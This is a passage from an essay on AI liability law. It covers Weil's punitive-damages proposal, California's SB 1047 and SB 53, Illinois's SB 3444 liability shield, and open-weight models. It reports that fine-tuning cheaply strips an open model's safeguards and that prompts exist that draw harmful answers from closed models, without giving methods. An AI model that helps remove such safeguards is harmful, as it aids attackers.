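The argument is weaker for the largest disasters, because a developer that contributed to a million deaths would go bankrupt long before it had paid for them, so the prospect of paying would not make it careful enough. Weil would therefore make developers pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system tricks 100 people into joining a risky clinical trial, and each suffers $100,000 in harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each victim receives an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

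Even if the skeptic is right that the chance of catastrophe was zero, the developer still owes the $2 billion because the jury disagreed. In this example, more than 99 percent of what the developer pays is for a catastrophe that did not happen and, according to the skeptic, could not have happened.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, he accepted that someone like Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI threatens human survival, would not worry much about being liable for it. An insurer would be more cautious, and the developer would have to persuade it to write an affordable policy, so even a skeptical developer would pay for the risk the insurer saw.

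Weil said in the same interview that juries don't have to estimate the risk precisely as long as they are not "systematically biased in one direction or the other." Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out when the true risk is well above zero, but not when it is zero, because damages can't be negative and so every mistake costs the developer money.

SB 1047 included neither of Weil's proposals. It did not require insurance, and it allowed punitive damages only under California's existing rule, which reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud. A developer of harmless models therefore had less to fear from the bill than from the system Weil preferred.

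### What SB 1047 made developers liable for

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* made developers liable for carelessness rather than for every harm a model might cause. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) describes an earlier standard, which required a developer's safety plan to provide "reasonable assurance" that it would prevent critical harm. After a disaster, a developer would have had difficulty convincing a jury that the assurance had been reasonable. The final text's standard of reasonable care concerns what the developer did, given what it could have known at the time.

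The bill listed four factors for a court to consider, none of which would have been decisive alone: the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

To recover damages for a critical harm, the Attorney General would have had to overcome several obstacles:

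- The model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, a phrase the bill did not define, by more than repeating publicly available information.
- If someone had combined the model with other software, the model had to have contributed materially to what the software could do.
- The developer had to have broken one of its duties under the bill.

For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the model had to carry out the attack itself or give "precise instructions" for it. Routine programming help would not have been enough, unless a court applied the bill's catch-all for other harms of comparable gravity.

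Victims could not sue under the bill. The Attorney General could seek damages and a fine of up to 10 percent of the market price of the computation used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

A violation could bring a fine even without a catastrophe, if it caused any death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer whose poor security let thieves misuse its model to steal a few thousand dollars could in principle have owed the full 10 percent. Weil also questioned why the fine should depend on the cost of training rather than the danger. The maximum fine did not scale with risk, because it was the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one that cost as much to train.

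The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before anyone was hurt. A judge who wrongly thought a model posed an unreasonable risk could have blocked its release.

### Existing negligence law and SB 53's small fines

Wiener's reply, that ordinary negligence law already exposed developers to broader liability, has support from an opponent. Dean Ball, the policy researcher who objected to making developers pay for other people's crimes, rejects the idea that AI is free from liability until a legislator intervenes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an early 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional. In the sequel, also in Hyperdimensional, he writes that "in all likelihood, tort liability already applies to AI systems." Tort law, which includes negligence, lets people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts.

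Ball also explains why software companies have rarely had to pay. Their customers usually agree to terms of service that disclaim liability. Most tort law deals with physical harm, and it is hard to prove that an intangible product caused any. Lawyers have also struggled to say what a careful software developer would do.

That last difficulty is even greater for frontier models. Weil points out that a plaintiff has to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to build a safe system. He also expects courts to ask narrow questions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil thinks they will likewise ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the model at all. A careful developer of a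 harmless model would therefore have little to fear from ordinary negligence law.

SB 1047 could have made such cases easier to win. It would have required developers to write down their precautions in enough detail for an outsider to check them, so the Attorney General could have pointed to the step a company skipped. Victims might have benefited too, because the bill left their existing rights alone, and under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a legal safety requirement can itself count as negligence. Wiener was probably right that existing law was broader, but a developer could still reasonably expect to lose more cases with the bill than without it.

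A developer has much less to lose under SB 53. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law caps penalties at $1 million, even for a catastrophe. Wiener told NBC News that SB 1047 had been "more of a liability-focused bill", while SB 53 was more about transparency. Victims who want compensation still have to sue under ordinary tort law.

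### Roundup and Bendectin

A company pays for what a court finds, which may differ from what happened. Ball's example in Hyperdimensional is the weedkiller Roundup. In 2014 a hose broke while Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper in California, was spraying it, and the chemical soaked him. A few months later, doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A San Francisco jury ordered the manufacturer, Monsanto, to pay $289 million, which appeals reduced to $21 million. About 154,000 other lawsuits followed and have cost Monsanto and its parent company, Bayer, more than $10 billion.

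Ball says there is almost no evidence that such brief exposure causes cancer. He says the US Environmental Protection Agency, the European Commission and the World Health Organization all consider glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, unlikely to cause cancer. But the WHO's cancer research agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, though a joint WHO panel concluded the next year that residues in food were unlikely to cause cancer. Because experts dispute whether Roundup is dangerous, it is weaker evidence that juries condemn harmless products.

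Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, is a clearer case. Its manufacturer, Merrell Dow, withdrew it from the American market in 1983 while facing many lawsuits that blamed it for birth defects. Large studies did not support the claim, and in 2013 the Food and Drug Administration approved a drug with the same two active ingredients.

Merrell Dow won most of the Bendectin cases, so h in the formula stayed low. The company still stopped selling the drug, largely because of what the lawsuits cost to fight and insure against, and pregnant women went without a useful drug for decades. hL leaves out both the legal expenses and the harm to these women because it counts only what a company owes after losing.

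The litigation did improve the federal courts. In one Bendectin case, Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, the Supreme Court told federal judges in 1993 to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. A company with a harmless product is probably safer in those courts now than Merrell Dow was.

Neither product closely resembles a frontier model under SB 1047. Lymphoma and birth defects are common enough that, among millions of users, many will develop them by coincidence, and each of these people can sue. Product liability law often lets them win without proving the manufacturer was careless. SB 1047, by contrast, required a violation, allowed only the Attorney General to sue, and reserved its largest damages for events that almost never happen.

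"Almost never" is accurate for nerve agent attacks but less accurate for cyberattacks. In 2017, years before ChatGPT, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. In 2024, an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies, cost its parent company more than $2 billion. Cyberattacks large enough to count as critical harms will therefore keep happening even if AI is harmless, and some of the attackers will have used a chatbot.

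Schwarcz and Wolff point out that when an attacker uses AI to find a weakness and write malware, the victim may never learn what role the AI played. This uncertainty mostly protects the developer, because the Attorney General would have had to prove that the model mattered. But the cases that came to court would be those with some evidence that the model helped, such as a chat log in the attacker's account. A jury that saw the log and a list of closed hospitals might overestimate the model's role.

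### Putting a price on mistaken liability

The following example is illustrative, and its probabilities are invented. A developer's model cost $100 million to train and can't meaningfully help anyone attack a power grid. In any year there is:

- a 1 in 5 chance of a cyberattack large enough to be a critical harm
- a 1 in 10 chance that the attackers used this developer's model
- a 1 in 4 chance that the Attorney General then sues
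- a 1 in 5 chance that the court wrongly finds the developer liable

Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaken liability each year. The minimum damage for a critical harm of this kind is $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation would be $10 million, so $510 million is at stake. The expected liability is therefore $510,000 a year. Someone with much more faith in courts might put the chance at one in a million, which would reduce the expected liability to $510 a year.

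| What the developer would owe | Amount | At 1 in a million | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages and fine under SB 1047 | $510 million | $510 | $510,000 |
| The fine alone, if victims would have won the damages anyway | $10 million | $10 | $10,000 |
| Damages and fine for an attack as costly as NotPetya | $10.01 billion | $10,010 | $10.01 million |
| The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | $1 | $1,000 |

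The two probabilities describe the same harmless model, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from how much each person trusts the courts. SB 1047's liability rule costs almost nothing for a skeptic who trusts them, but about a third of The Future Society's $1.5 million compliance estimate for one who doesn't.

The second row supports Wiener's point. If victims could already have won the $500 million in a negligence suit, the bill would have added only the fine, because courts don't normally make a defendant pay twice for the same loss. The third row is worse for supporters. The $500 million is a minimum, and SB 1047 had no limit on damages.

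Legal fees are an additional cost. In the example, the Attorney General sues in 1 year out of 200. If a defense costs $20 million, that adds an average of $100,000 a year, including cases the developer wins. A developer that lost could also have had to pay the state's legal costs.

Many companies would pay more than the expected cost of a large judgment to avoid the risk of one. A $510 million judgment would be 1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $51 billion a year, but it could ruin one that takes in $500 million. Bankruptcy limits the smaller company's loss to its assets, but its owners could still lose their entire investment.

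Insurance would turn this small chance of ruin into a yearly premium. Weil said in 2024 that liability policies usually topped out at about $10 billion, so in principle a company could insure against a judgment of $510 million. If the insurer charged twice the expected loss, the premium would be about $1 million a year.

But insurers may not know the expected loss. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how insurers struggled to insure against cyberattacks, for which they had little data. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also set most prices by a company's revenue or industry because they couldn't tell how well it protected itself. If they priced AI coverage the same way, a developer of harmless models would pay roughly as much as a reckless rival of the same size.

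### The chilling effect on large developers

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful and useful activity because they fear legal consequences. A developer covered by a safety bill might delay a harmless model by six months, make it refuse ordinary questions about viruses, or decide not to publish its weights. Most of the loss would fall on people who would have used the model.

Liability has had this effect in other industries. Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that after American courts expanded liability in the mid-20th century, vaccine makers left the US market, cities removed diving boards from swimming pools, and medical malpractice premiums rose 30 percent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. These are examples rather than measurements of the effect. Ball also mostly blames strict liability, which can make a company pay however careful it was. He describes reasonable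 care, the standard in SB 1047, as much more lenient.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, provides better evidence. It studies companies that sold plastics to makers of medical implants and faced a surge of lawsuits when some implants failed. Innovation in implants fell substantially afterwards. The parallel with AI is fairly close, because a model developer also supplies a general-purpose product that other companies build on. But liability can also encourage invention. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by the same economists, found that laws limiting doctors' liability led to fewer new medical devices, probably because doctors who feared lawsuits had been willing to pay for safer equipment.

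Neither study concerns AI, and there seems to be no comparable research on frontier developers. Weil argues that the fear that liability will discourage innovation is overstated, because companies will still have strong incentives to invest in AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. This is plausible for a product worth billions of dollars, but he gives no data.

Ball provides some evidence against his own side. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that AI bills with significantly broader negligence liability than SB 1047 were advancing in many states in early 2025 without a similar outcry. Some technology companies supported them. If fear of liability had driven the opposition to SB 1047, the broader bills should have alarmed the industry more. The difference suggests that SB 1047's opponents had other concerns, such as the precedent it would set, though companies may not have noticed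 the later bills.

Ball also thinks liability gives companies only a weak reason to guard against catastrophes, because the potential costs are so extreme that managers tend to put them out of mind. If he is right, few developers will hold back a useful model for fear of a $10 billion judgment. But the threat won't make them much more careful either, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely mainly on liability to prevent catastrophes.

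Fear of lawsuits can also discourage safety work. Schwarcz and Wolff write that after a cyberattack, the lawyers insurers provide sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. An AI company might likewise avoid studying a danger that it could later be accused of ignoring. SB 1047 was meant to prevent this by requiring developers to keep their test results and courts to consider how rigorously a company had investigated the risks.

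### A liability shield in Illinois

In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Wired, quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), described the endorsement as an apparent change of strategy for OpenAI, which had mainly opposed bills that could make AI companies liable.

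The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) went further than a cap. It would have exempted a developer from liability for any critical harm it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety plan and a report on the model and had followed the plan before release. Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting criminally on its own. A careless developer could therefore have been liable for an attack that killed 99 people but not for one that killed 100.

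Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a person's state of mind typically doesn't matter in the law on highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible."

OpenAI soon retreated. In May, Miller quoted a Transformer report that an OpenAI representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, had told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said the company had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for approval. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which became law. As of that April, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) listed a February referral to a committee as the bill's last action.

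OpenAI appears to be the only major developer that publicly backed the bill, so its support is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Wanting a liability shield also doesn't prove that a company believes the harms are possible, because a company that thought they were imaginary could still want protection against mistaken verdicts. OpenAI has never claimed that catastrophes are impossible, and it says it wanted other parts of the bill.

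### Why safe reactors needed a liability cap

Similarly, critics of nuclear power have long asked why the industry needed a cap on its liability if reactors were as safe as it claimed. Congress set the cap in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Operators had to buy all the private insurance they could get, about $60 million at the time, and the government promised up to another $500 million. Nobody would owe victims anything beyond that.

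Executives who sincerely believed their reactors were safe could still refuse to build them, because even a very unlikely accident can be too expensive for any company to risk. A government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in property damage. If the chance of that accident was one in a million each year, the expected property damage was only $7,000 a year. But insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base a price on, and would cover less than 1 percent of the worst case.

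Their demand for a cap therefore showed that they, or their insurers and investors, put the chance above zero, though they may not have thought reactors were dangerous. Reactors have a good safety record, and Weil, who opposes copying Price-Anderson for AI, says nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas.

An AI developer that considers catastrophe very unlikely can ask for a liability cap for the same reason. One that considers it impossible has to rely on the fear of mistaken verdicts or overcautious insurers. That developer could borrow the no-burden argument and say that a cap costs the public nothing, since no catastrophe will ever trigger it.

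If the risk is real, a liability cap leaves victims or taxpayers to pay for the worst disasters and gives developers less reason to prevent them. Weil rejects the nuclear model because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Ball is more open to it, and suggests in Hyperdimensional that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's may be a long-term solution once people understand catastrophic AI risks better.

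A legislature worried about mistaken verdicts could instead require stronger proof that a model made a real difference to the harm. A developer would still owe the full cost of a disaster that its model had clearly helped cause, while the owner of a harmless model would be less likely to lose in court. But some victims would go uncompensated because attackers had destroyed the evidence of how they used the model.

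## Open-weight models and the people who build on them

The cost formula leaves out the startups and researchers who rely on free models. If Meta keeps a model's weights private because it fears lawsuits, these users have to pay for another model or use a weaker one, even if no AI model ever contributes to a catastrophe.

### The critics' case

Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argued in Fortune that SB 1047 would hold a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused it (*‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, 2024). She wrote that developers cannot predict every use, so they would "pull back and act defensively." In her view, universities and small companies would suffer most because they depend on models they could not afford to train. Li thought the bill would deal "a death knell to academic AI", although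 she acknowledged that academic models fell below its threshold.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, he wrote, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he predicted that some developers would hire expensive lawyers and others would not release their most advanced products. He worried that a developer might sincerely think its precautions were reasonable, only for a jury to disagree years later.

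Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, told the bill's authors in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) that fear of legal consequences could discourage openness. He thought only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would be able to make general-purpose tools.

Meta's opinion matters more than most because Meta was deciding whether to publish its models. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports that Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, argued in a letter that holding developers liable for situations they could not prevent would discourage them from keeping their technology open. His letter is the nearest thing to direct evidence of a chilling effect, but Meta was lobbying against the bill. The startup investor Y Combinator went further, claiming that the shutdown and testing requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source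 AI development." Senator Wiener quoted and denied this claim in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024).

Some open-source organizations were milder. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible AI development and wanted him to improve the bill so it would not harm the open-source community.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

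A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, close a customer's account and fix a safeguard that people have learned to evade. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people hold. So it has to take all its precautions before release, and anyone who downloads the model can then undo some of them.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives the example of Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight Chinese model that repeated the Chinese government's position when asked about Taiwan or the detention of Uyghurs. Other developers fine-tuned it into a model called Dolphin, which answered the same questions quite differently. The fine-tuning took about 0.03 percent as long as the original training.

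For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 0.03 percent of the training compute is 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That much compute costs about $42,000 at the rate used earlier of $2 per chip-hour. If safeguards against weapons advice are as easy to remove as political censorship, a small criminal group could afford to remove them from a model that cost $139 million to train.

Ng points out that users have found prompts that get even carefully trained closed models to give harmful answers. The developer of a closed model can respond when it learns of such a prompt, but Ng knew of no defense against fine-tuning that removes an open model's safeguards.

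Howard concluded that a developer could never show an open-weight model to be safe, so a law requiring this would stop the release of every open model large enough to be covered. He overstated SB 1047, which required reasonable precautions rather than proof of safety. But he was right that an open developer has fewer precautions available, and a court might reasonably expect it to compensate by testing more thoroughly.

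Howard proposed regulating deployment, meaning running a model as part of a product or service, and leaving the publication of weights alone. This would protect open developers completely but do little about a terrorist who downloads a model and runs it in secret. Howard accepted that regulation cannot physically stop someone from removing a safeguard.

### The shutdown requirement

SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down, which critics called a "kill switch." Li feared that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if someone could delete it. Wiener told Piper (2024) that many people in the open-source community had raised the shutdown requirement with him.

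He amended the bill in response. In his letter to Y Combinator, he wrote that in his view the original developer had never been responsible for copies it no longer controlled, and that the new wording made this "crystal clear." The California State Assembly committee analysis told the open-source community to "rest easy" about a kill switch in the models it downloads.

Li's article appeared more than a month after Wiener's letter and did not mention the change. The AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed out the omission in a public reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*. The supporters were right about this, and the shutdown requirement gave Meta no reason to withhold a model. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener called the requirement more favorable to open developers than to closed ones, because open developers had no duty to shut down the copies they had given away.

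The amendment also shows that protecting open models can have a downside if the danger is real. Models held by thousands of strangers are the hardest to shut down in an emergency, and the law would not have required anyone to be able to shut them down.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, still expected a significant burden after the amendments. In *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview from Stanford Law School, he said open developers could not ensure that an off switch worked or track the changes other people made. The amendment dealt with the off switch but did not settle who was responsible for those changes.

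### Derivative models and the $10 million line

SB 1047 required a developer to consider the risks of both its model and any derivatives, which are models made by modifying the original. According to a law firm's July summary (Foley, 2024), derivatives included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

That figure had replaced the 25 percent test from June. In August, legislators added the requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

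Suppose Meta had published a covered model under the final text and two companies fine-tuned it, again paying $2 per chip-hour.

- **Below the line.** A medical startup uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt the model to clinical notes, at a cost of about $7 million. It owes nothing under the bill. If someone later uses its version to help make a weapon, the Attorney General could still ask whether Meta had taken reasonable care before publishing the original.
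- **Above the line.** A larger company uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $56 million. It becomes the developer of a new covered model and has to write a safety plan, test the model and hire an auditor. Meta remains responsible for its original model but not for this one.

Protecting the startup partly burdens Meta, because the more fine-tuning a small company can do without becoming a developer, the more changes Meta has to worry about. Critics who wanted to protect both startups and open releases were therefore making conflicting demands, unless nobody was to be responsible for models that a startup had fine-tuned without becoming a developer.

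The threshold also has little to do with danger. Removing safeguards for $42,000 takes about a thousandth of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so Meta could remain responsible for a model modified this way. Before the $10 million test existed, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, wrote that the rule on derivatives could "keep Meta's lawyers up at night." His *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in Understanding AI, suggested that the only way to comply might be not to publish a model's weights.

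Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, told Lee, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." This makes sense if the model would give a terrorist substantial help that was not available elsewhere, but Lee thought it made much less sense for more ordinary risks. A truck full of fertilizer and diesel fuel can be a bomb, but nobody requires truck makers to certify that their trucks will never be used this way. He also pointed out that a model that helps one attacker find a software flaw can help many companies fix theirs, and that it was unclear whether a court would count this benefit in Meta's favor.

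Wiener also replied that open developers could already be sued for negligence. Meta had published several generations of its Llama models despite that risk, which suggests that some fear of liability doesn't prevent open release. But a larger legal risk may still deter a company, and SB 1047 would have added documented duties and a new plaintiff, the Attorney General.

### Whether a harmless model stays harmless

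Wiener came close to making the no-burden argument in his open letter of May 2024. He wrote that frontier models might never develop hazardous capabilities, "in which case developers will have minimal obligations under this bill beyond testing." For open models, this holds only if a harmless model stays harmless after a stranger modifies it.

If no AI system can help cause a catastrophe, then no modified model can either, since it is also an AI system. Meta would then have nothing to fear from any derivative of its models, as long as courts ruled correctly.

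A reader called FeepingCreature made the argument in the comments on Lee's article at Understanding AI, asking, "Who cares if you're liable for something that won't happen?" Another reader, Malcolm Sharpe, replied that the bill also imposed requirements beyond liability, such as audits, and that any extra friction would discourage valuable releases like Llama 3.1.

Sharpe was right that audits cost money, but a developer would have had to pay for them whether or not it published the weights. That expense might have discouraged it from training a large model at all, though it gave the developer no particular reason to keep a finished model closed. Only costs that are higher for open models, such as more thorough testing and possible liability for derivatives, give a developer a reason to do that.

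Those costs depend on what the developer can know. A model can seem harmless because it lacks a dangerous ability or because its training makes it refuse to use one. Fine-tuning can easily remove the refusals, and someone with the right data might also use it to add the ability, though that is usually harder. So before publishing a model, a developer has to test it without its safeguards and guess what abilities skilled outsiders could add.

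Testing what an open-weight model could do after others modify it is difficult but not impossible. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that it still fell below the company's threshold for "high" risk. No frontier AI law required this testing at the time. A developer with results like these would have had a good defense under a standard of reasonable care.

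The results could still become outdated if somebody discovered a better fine-tuning method two years later, and OpenAI could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. A closed developer that is unsure about a new finding can restrict access for a month while it investigates. An open developer cannot reverse a release, so the same uncertainty gives it more reason to wait before releasing.

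A court would also have trouble knowing whether the model made a difference. The developer of a closed model might have records showing that an attacker asked the model only for routine help. The developer of an open model has no such records, because the attacker ran it on a private machine. This makes it harder for the Attorney General to prove that the model made a difference, and for the developer to rebut that claim.

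The reply works for an obviously harmless model, but it is much weaker for a harmless model at the frontier, because the developer has to convince itself, and then perhaps a judge, that the model is harmless. Even a skeptic who is certain that catastrophe is impossible may expect Meta's lawyers to have doubts.

### What other people lose

Even a small cost to a developer can cause a large loss to others, because a developer that gives its model away receives only part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights is worth $20 million to the developer and $500 million to everyone who would use them. If publishing adds $25 million in testing and expected liability, the developer will keep the weights private to avoid a net loss of $5 million, and other people will lose as much as $500 million.

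Meta's own share of the benefit may be larger than that. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an essay Lee quotes that the company had saved billions of dollars by publishing its hardware designs and letting suppliers standardize on them. A company that expects similar savings from open models will accept more legal risk.

Users also lose less than the full value of the withheld model, because they have alternatives. They can keep using existing open models, which nobody can recall. *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, hosted by the think tank R Street, acknowledged that the bill would not ban any of these models but warned of a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open AI near the frontier. Startups could also turn to foreign models. In June 2024 Howard already considered two Chinese models generally stronger than Llama 3 70B, the leading open model from California, though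 he regarded growing dependence on Chinese software as a harm in itself.

Lee expected a two-tier market, with strong closed models and much weaker open ones. When a reader replied that this sounded like the existing market, Lee answered that the bill could make the gap much bigger. The size of the gap is the right thing to measure, because a startup loses little if the best open model is a few months behind but a lot if it is several years behind.

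For researchers, paying for a closed model is often a poor substitute for having its weights. Howard explains that researchers need to study a model's weights and internal calculations to understand how it behaves, and the coalition letter warned that the bill could slow safety research for this reason. Withholding weights could therefore make it harder to find out whether the risks are real.

Academics disagreed about whether this was reason enough to oppose the bill. An *Open Letter* with 228 signatories urged Newsom to veto it, predicting a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Safe Secure AI's *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* said that many of its signatories worked with open models every day and valued them for research, but that some future models might carry more risks than benefits, as researchers in other fields sometimes conclude about their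 own work.

If that is right, victims of an attack are also third parties who had no say in the decision to publish the model. The mismatch that makes a developer too cautious about publishing a harmless model can also lead it to publish a dangerous one too readily.

### Open weights under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 covers open-weight models but gives developers much less reason to withhold them. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so a large developer must publish its report on the model by the time it releases the weights, as it would when deploying a closed model. The security practices in the developer's framework concern weights it has not released. The law also adds no damages for disasters that other people cause with the developer's model.

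There is no shutdown requirement either. According to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, a 2025 draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but not to maintain that ability. Incident reporting may even be lighter for an open-weight developer, because a company that can't see how people use its model will discover fewer incidents to report.

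The amended RAISE Act treats open weights much the same way. Hochul's amendments removed a deployment ban that could have been a greater obstacle, because it would have required open-weight developers to judge what others might do with the weights.

*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, reported that the industry's complaints changed along with the legislation. Opponents of SB 1047 had warned that liability would hurt small companies, but this complaint no longer fitted a bill that mainly required large companies to publish and follow safety policies. For SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the no-burden argument is therefore fairly strong when applied to people who build on open models. They have no obligations under either law, and the laws do little to make publishing weights riskier than withholding them.

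### The record of open releases

American developers kept publishing large models while SB 1047 was pending and after the veto. The table lists some of the most prominent releases and one model that Meta kept closed.

| Date | Model | Weights | Legal situation in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Meta's Llama 2 | Published | No frontier AI bill |
| March 2024 | xAI's Grok-1 | Published | SB 1047 pending |
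| June 2024 | Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B | Published | SB 1047 pending |
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Published | SB 1047 pending |
| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Published | SB 1047 vetoed, SB 53 pending |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss models | Published | SB 53 pending |
| August 2025 | xAI's Grok 2.5 | Published | SB 53 pending |
| April 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | Kept private | SB 53 in force |
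| August 2026 | Meta's Muse Glimmer | Published | SB 53 in force |

The releases of 2024 are weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have done, because the bill was not in force and the models were too small for it to cover. In the spring of 2024, Mowshowitz wrote in *Q and A on proposed SB 1047* that he thought Meta's planned largest Llama 3 model was the only open one anywhere near the bill's threshold. Meta reported that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold. It remains unknown whether Meta would have released a model above the threshold with SB 1047 in force.

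Meta began to turn towards closed models before SB 53 became law. In July 2025, two months before Newsom signed the bill, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." Axios reported the launch of Muse Spark in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), three months after SB 53 took effect, but that timing is weak evidence that the law was responsible because Meta's position had already begun to change.

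Meta seems never to have said publicly that it kept Muse Spark private because of SB 53. Commercial motives are at least as plausible, since a company that spends billions of dollars on a model may want to sell access to it rather than give it to competitors. Four months later, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer under the same law, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). SB 53 therefore did not stop Meta from releasing open-weight models altogether. The law may still have had an effect, because the two models may differ in size and ability, and Meta might have published more without it.

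OpenAI was also cautious before any of these laws applied. In July 2025 it delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. Developers can evidently hesitate over an open release because of the risk itself, so it is hard to tell how much more a law makes them hesitate.

In the clearest case of a developer blaming regulation, Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. Representative Lofgren cited this decision in her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, as evidence that companies might do the same in California. The decision shows that a large developer may withhold open weights from an entire market over legal uncertainty.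 But Meta's main concern was reportedly whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' data, which is unrelated to catastrophic harm.

By the summer of 2026, the industry was worried about federal restrictions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter defending open weights, signed by 235 companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Y Combinator and, later, OpenAI. Willison read it as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open models in the name of safety. That August, in *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz argued that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks and also let anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides about it. If he is right, stricter future safety laws will have to remove some of the protection that SB 53 leaves to open developers.

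## Fictional, speculative and uncertain risks

The no-burden argument applies only if the feared harms are not real. A critic who calls them speculative may mean any of these:

- The harm is impossible.
- The harm is possible, but present evidence gives no good reason to expect it.
- Nobody knows how likely the harm is.

Whether a risk is fictional, speculative or uncertain affects the expected cost of a duty that applies only if tests find a danger. Suppose a law makes a developer spend $50 million on extra safeguards if tests find a dangerous ability in its model. A developer that considers such an ability impossible, and trusts the tests, expects the duty to cost nothing. If it sees a 2 percent chance that the tests will find one, the expected cost is $1 million. If it can only say that the chance is between zero and 20 percent, the expected cost is between zero and $10 million.

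Anyone who sees some chance of harm has to ask whether the law would prevent enough of it to justify the cost.

### Critics who wanted evidence first

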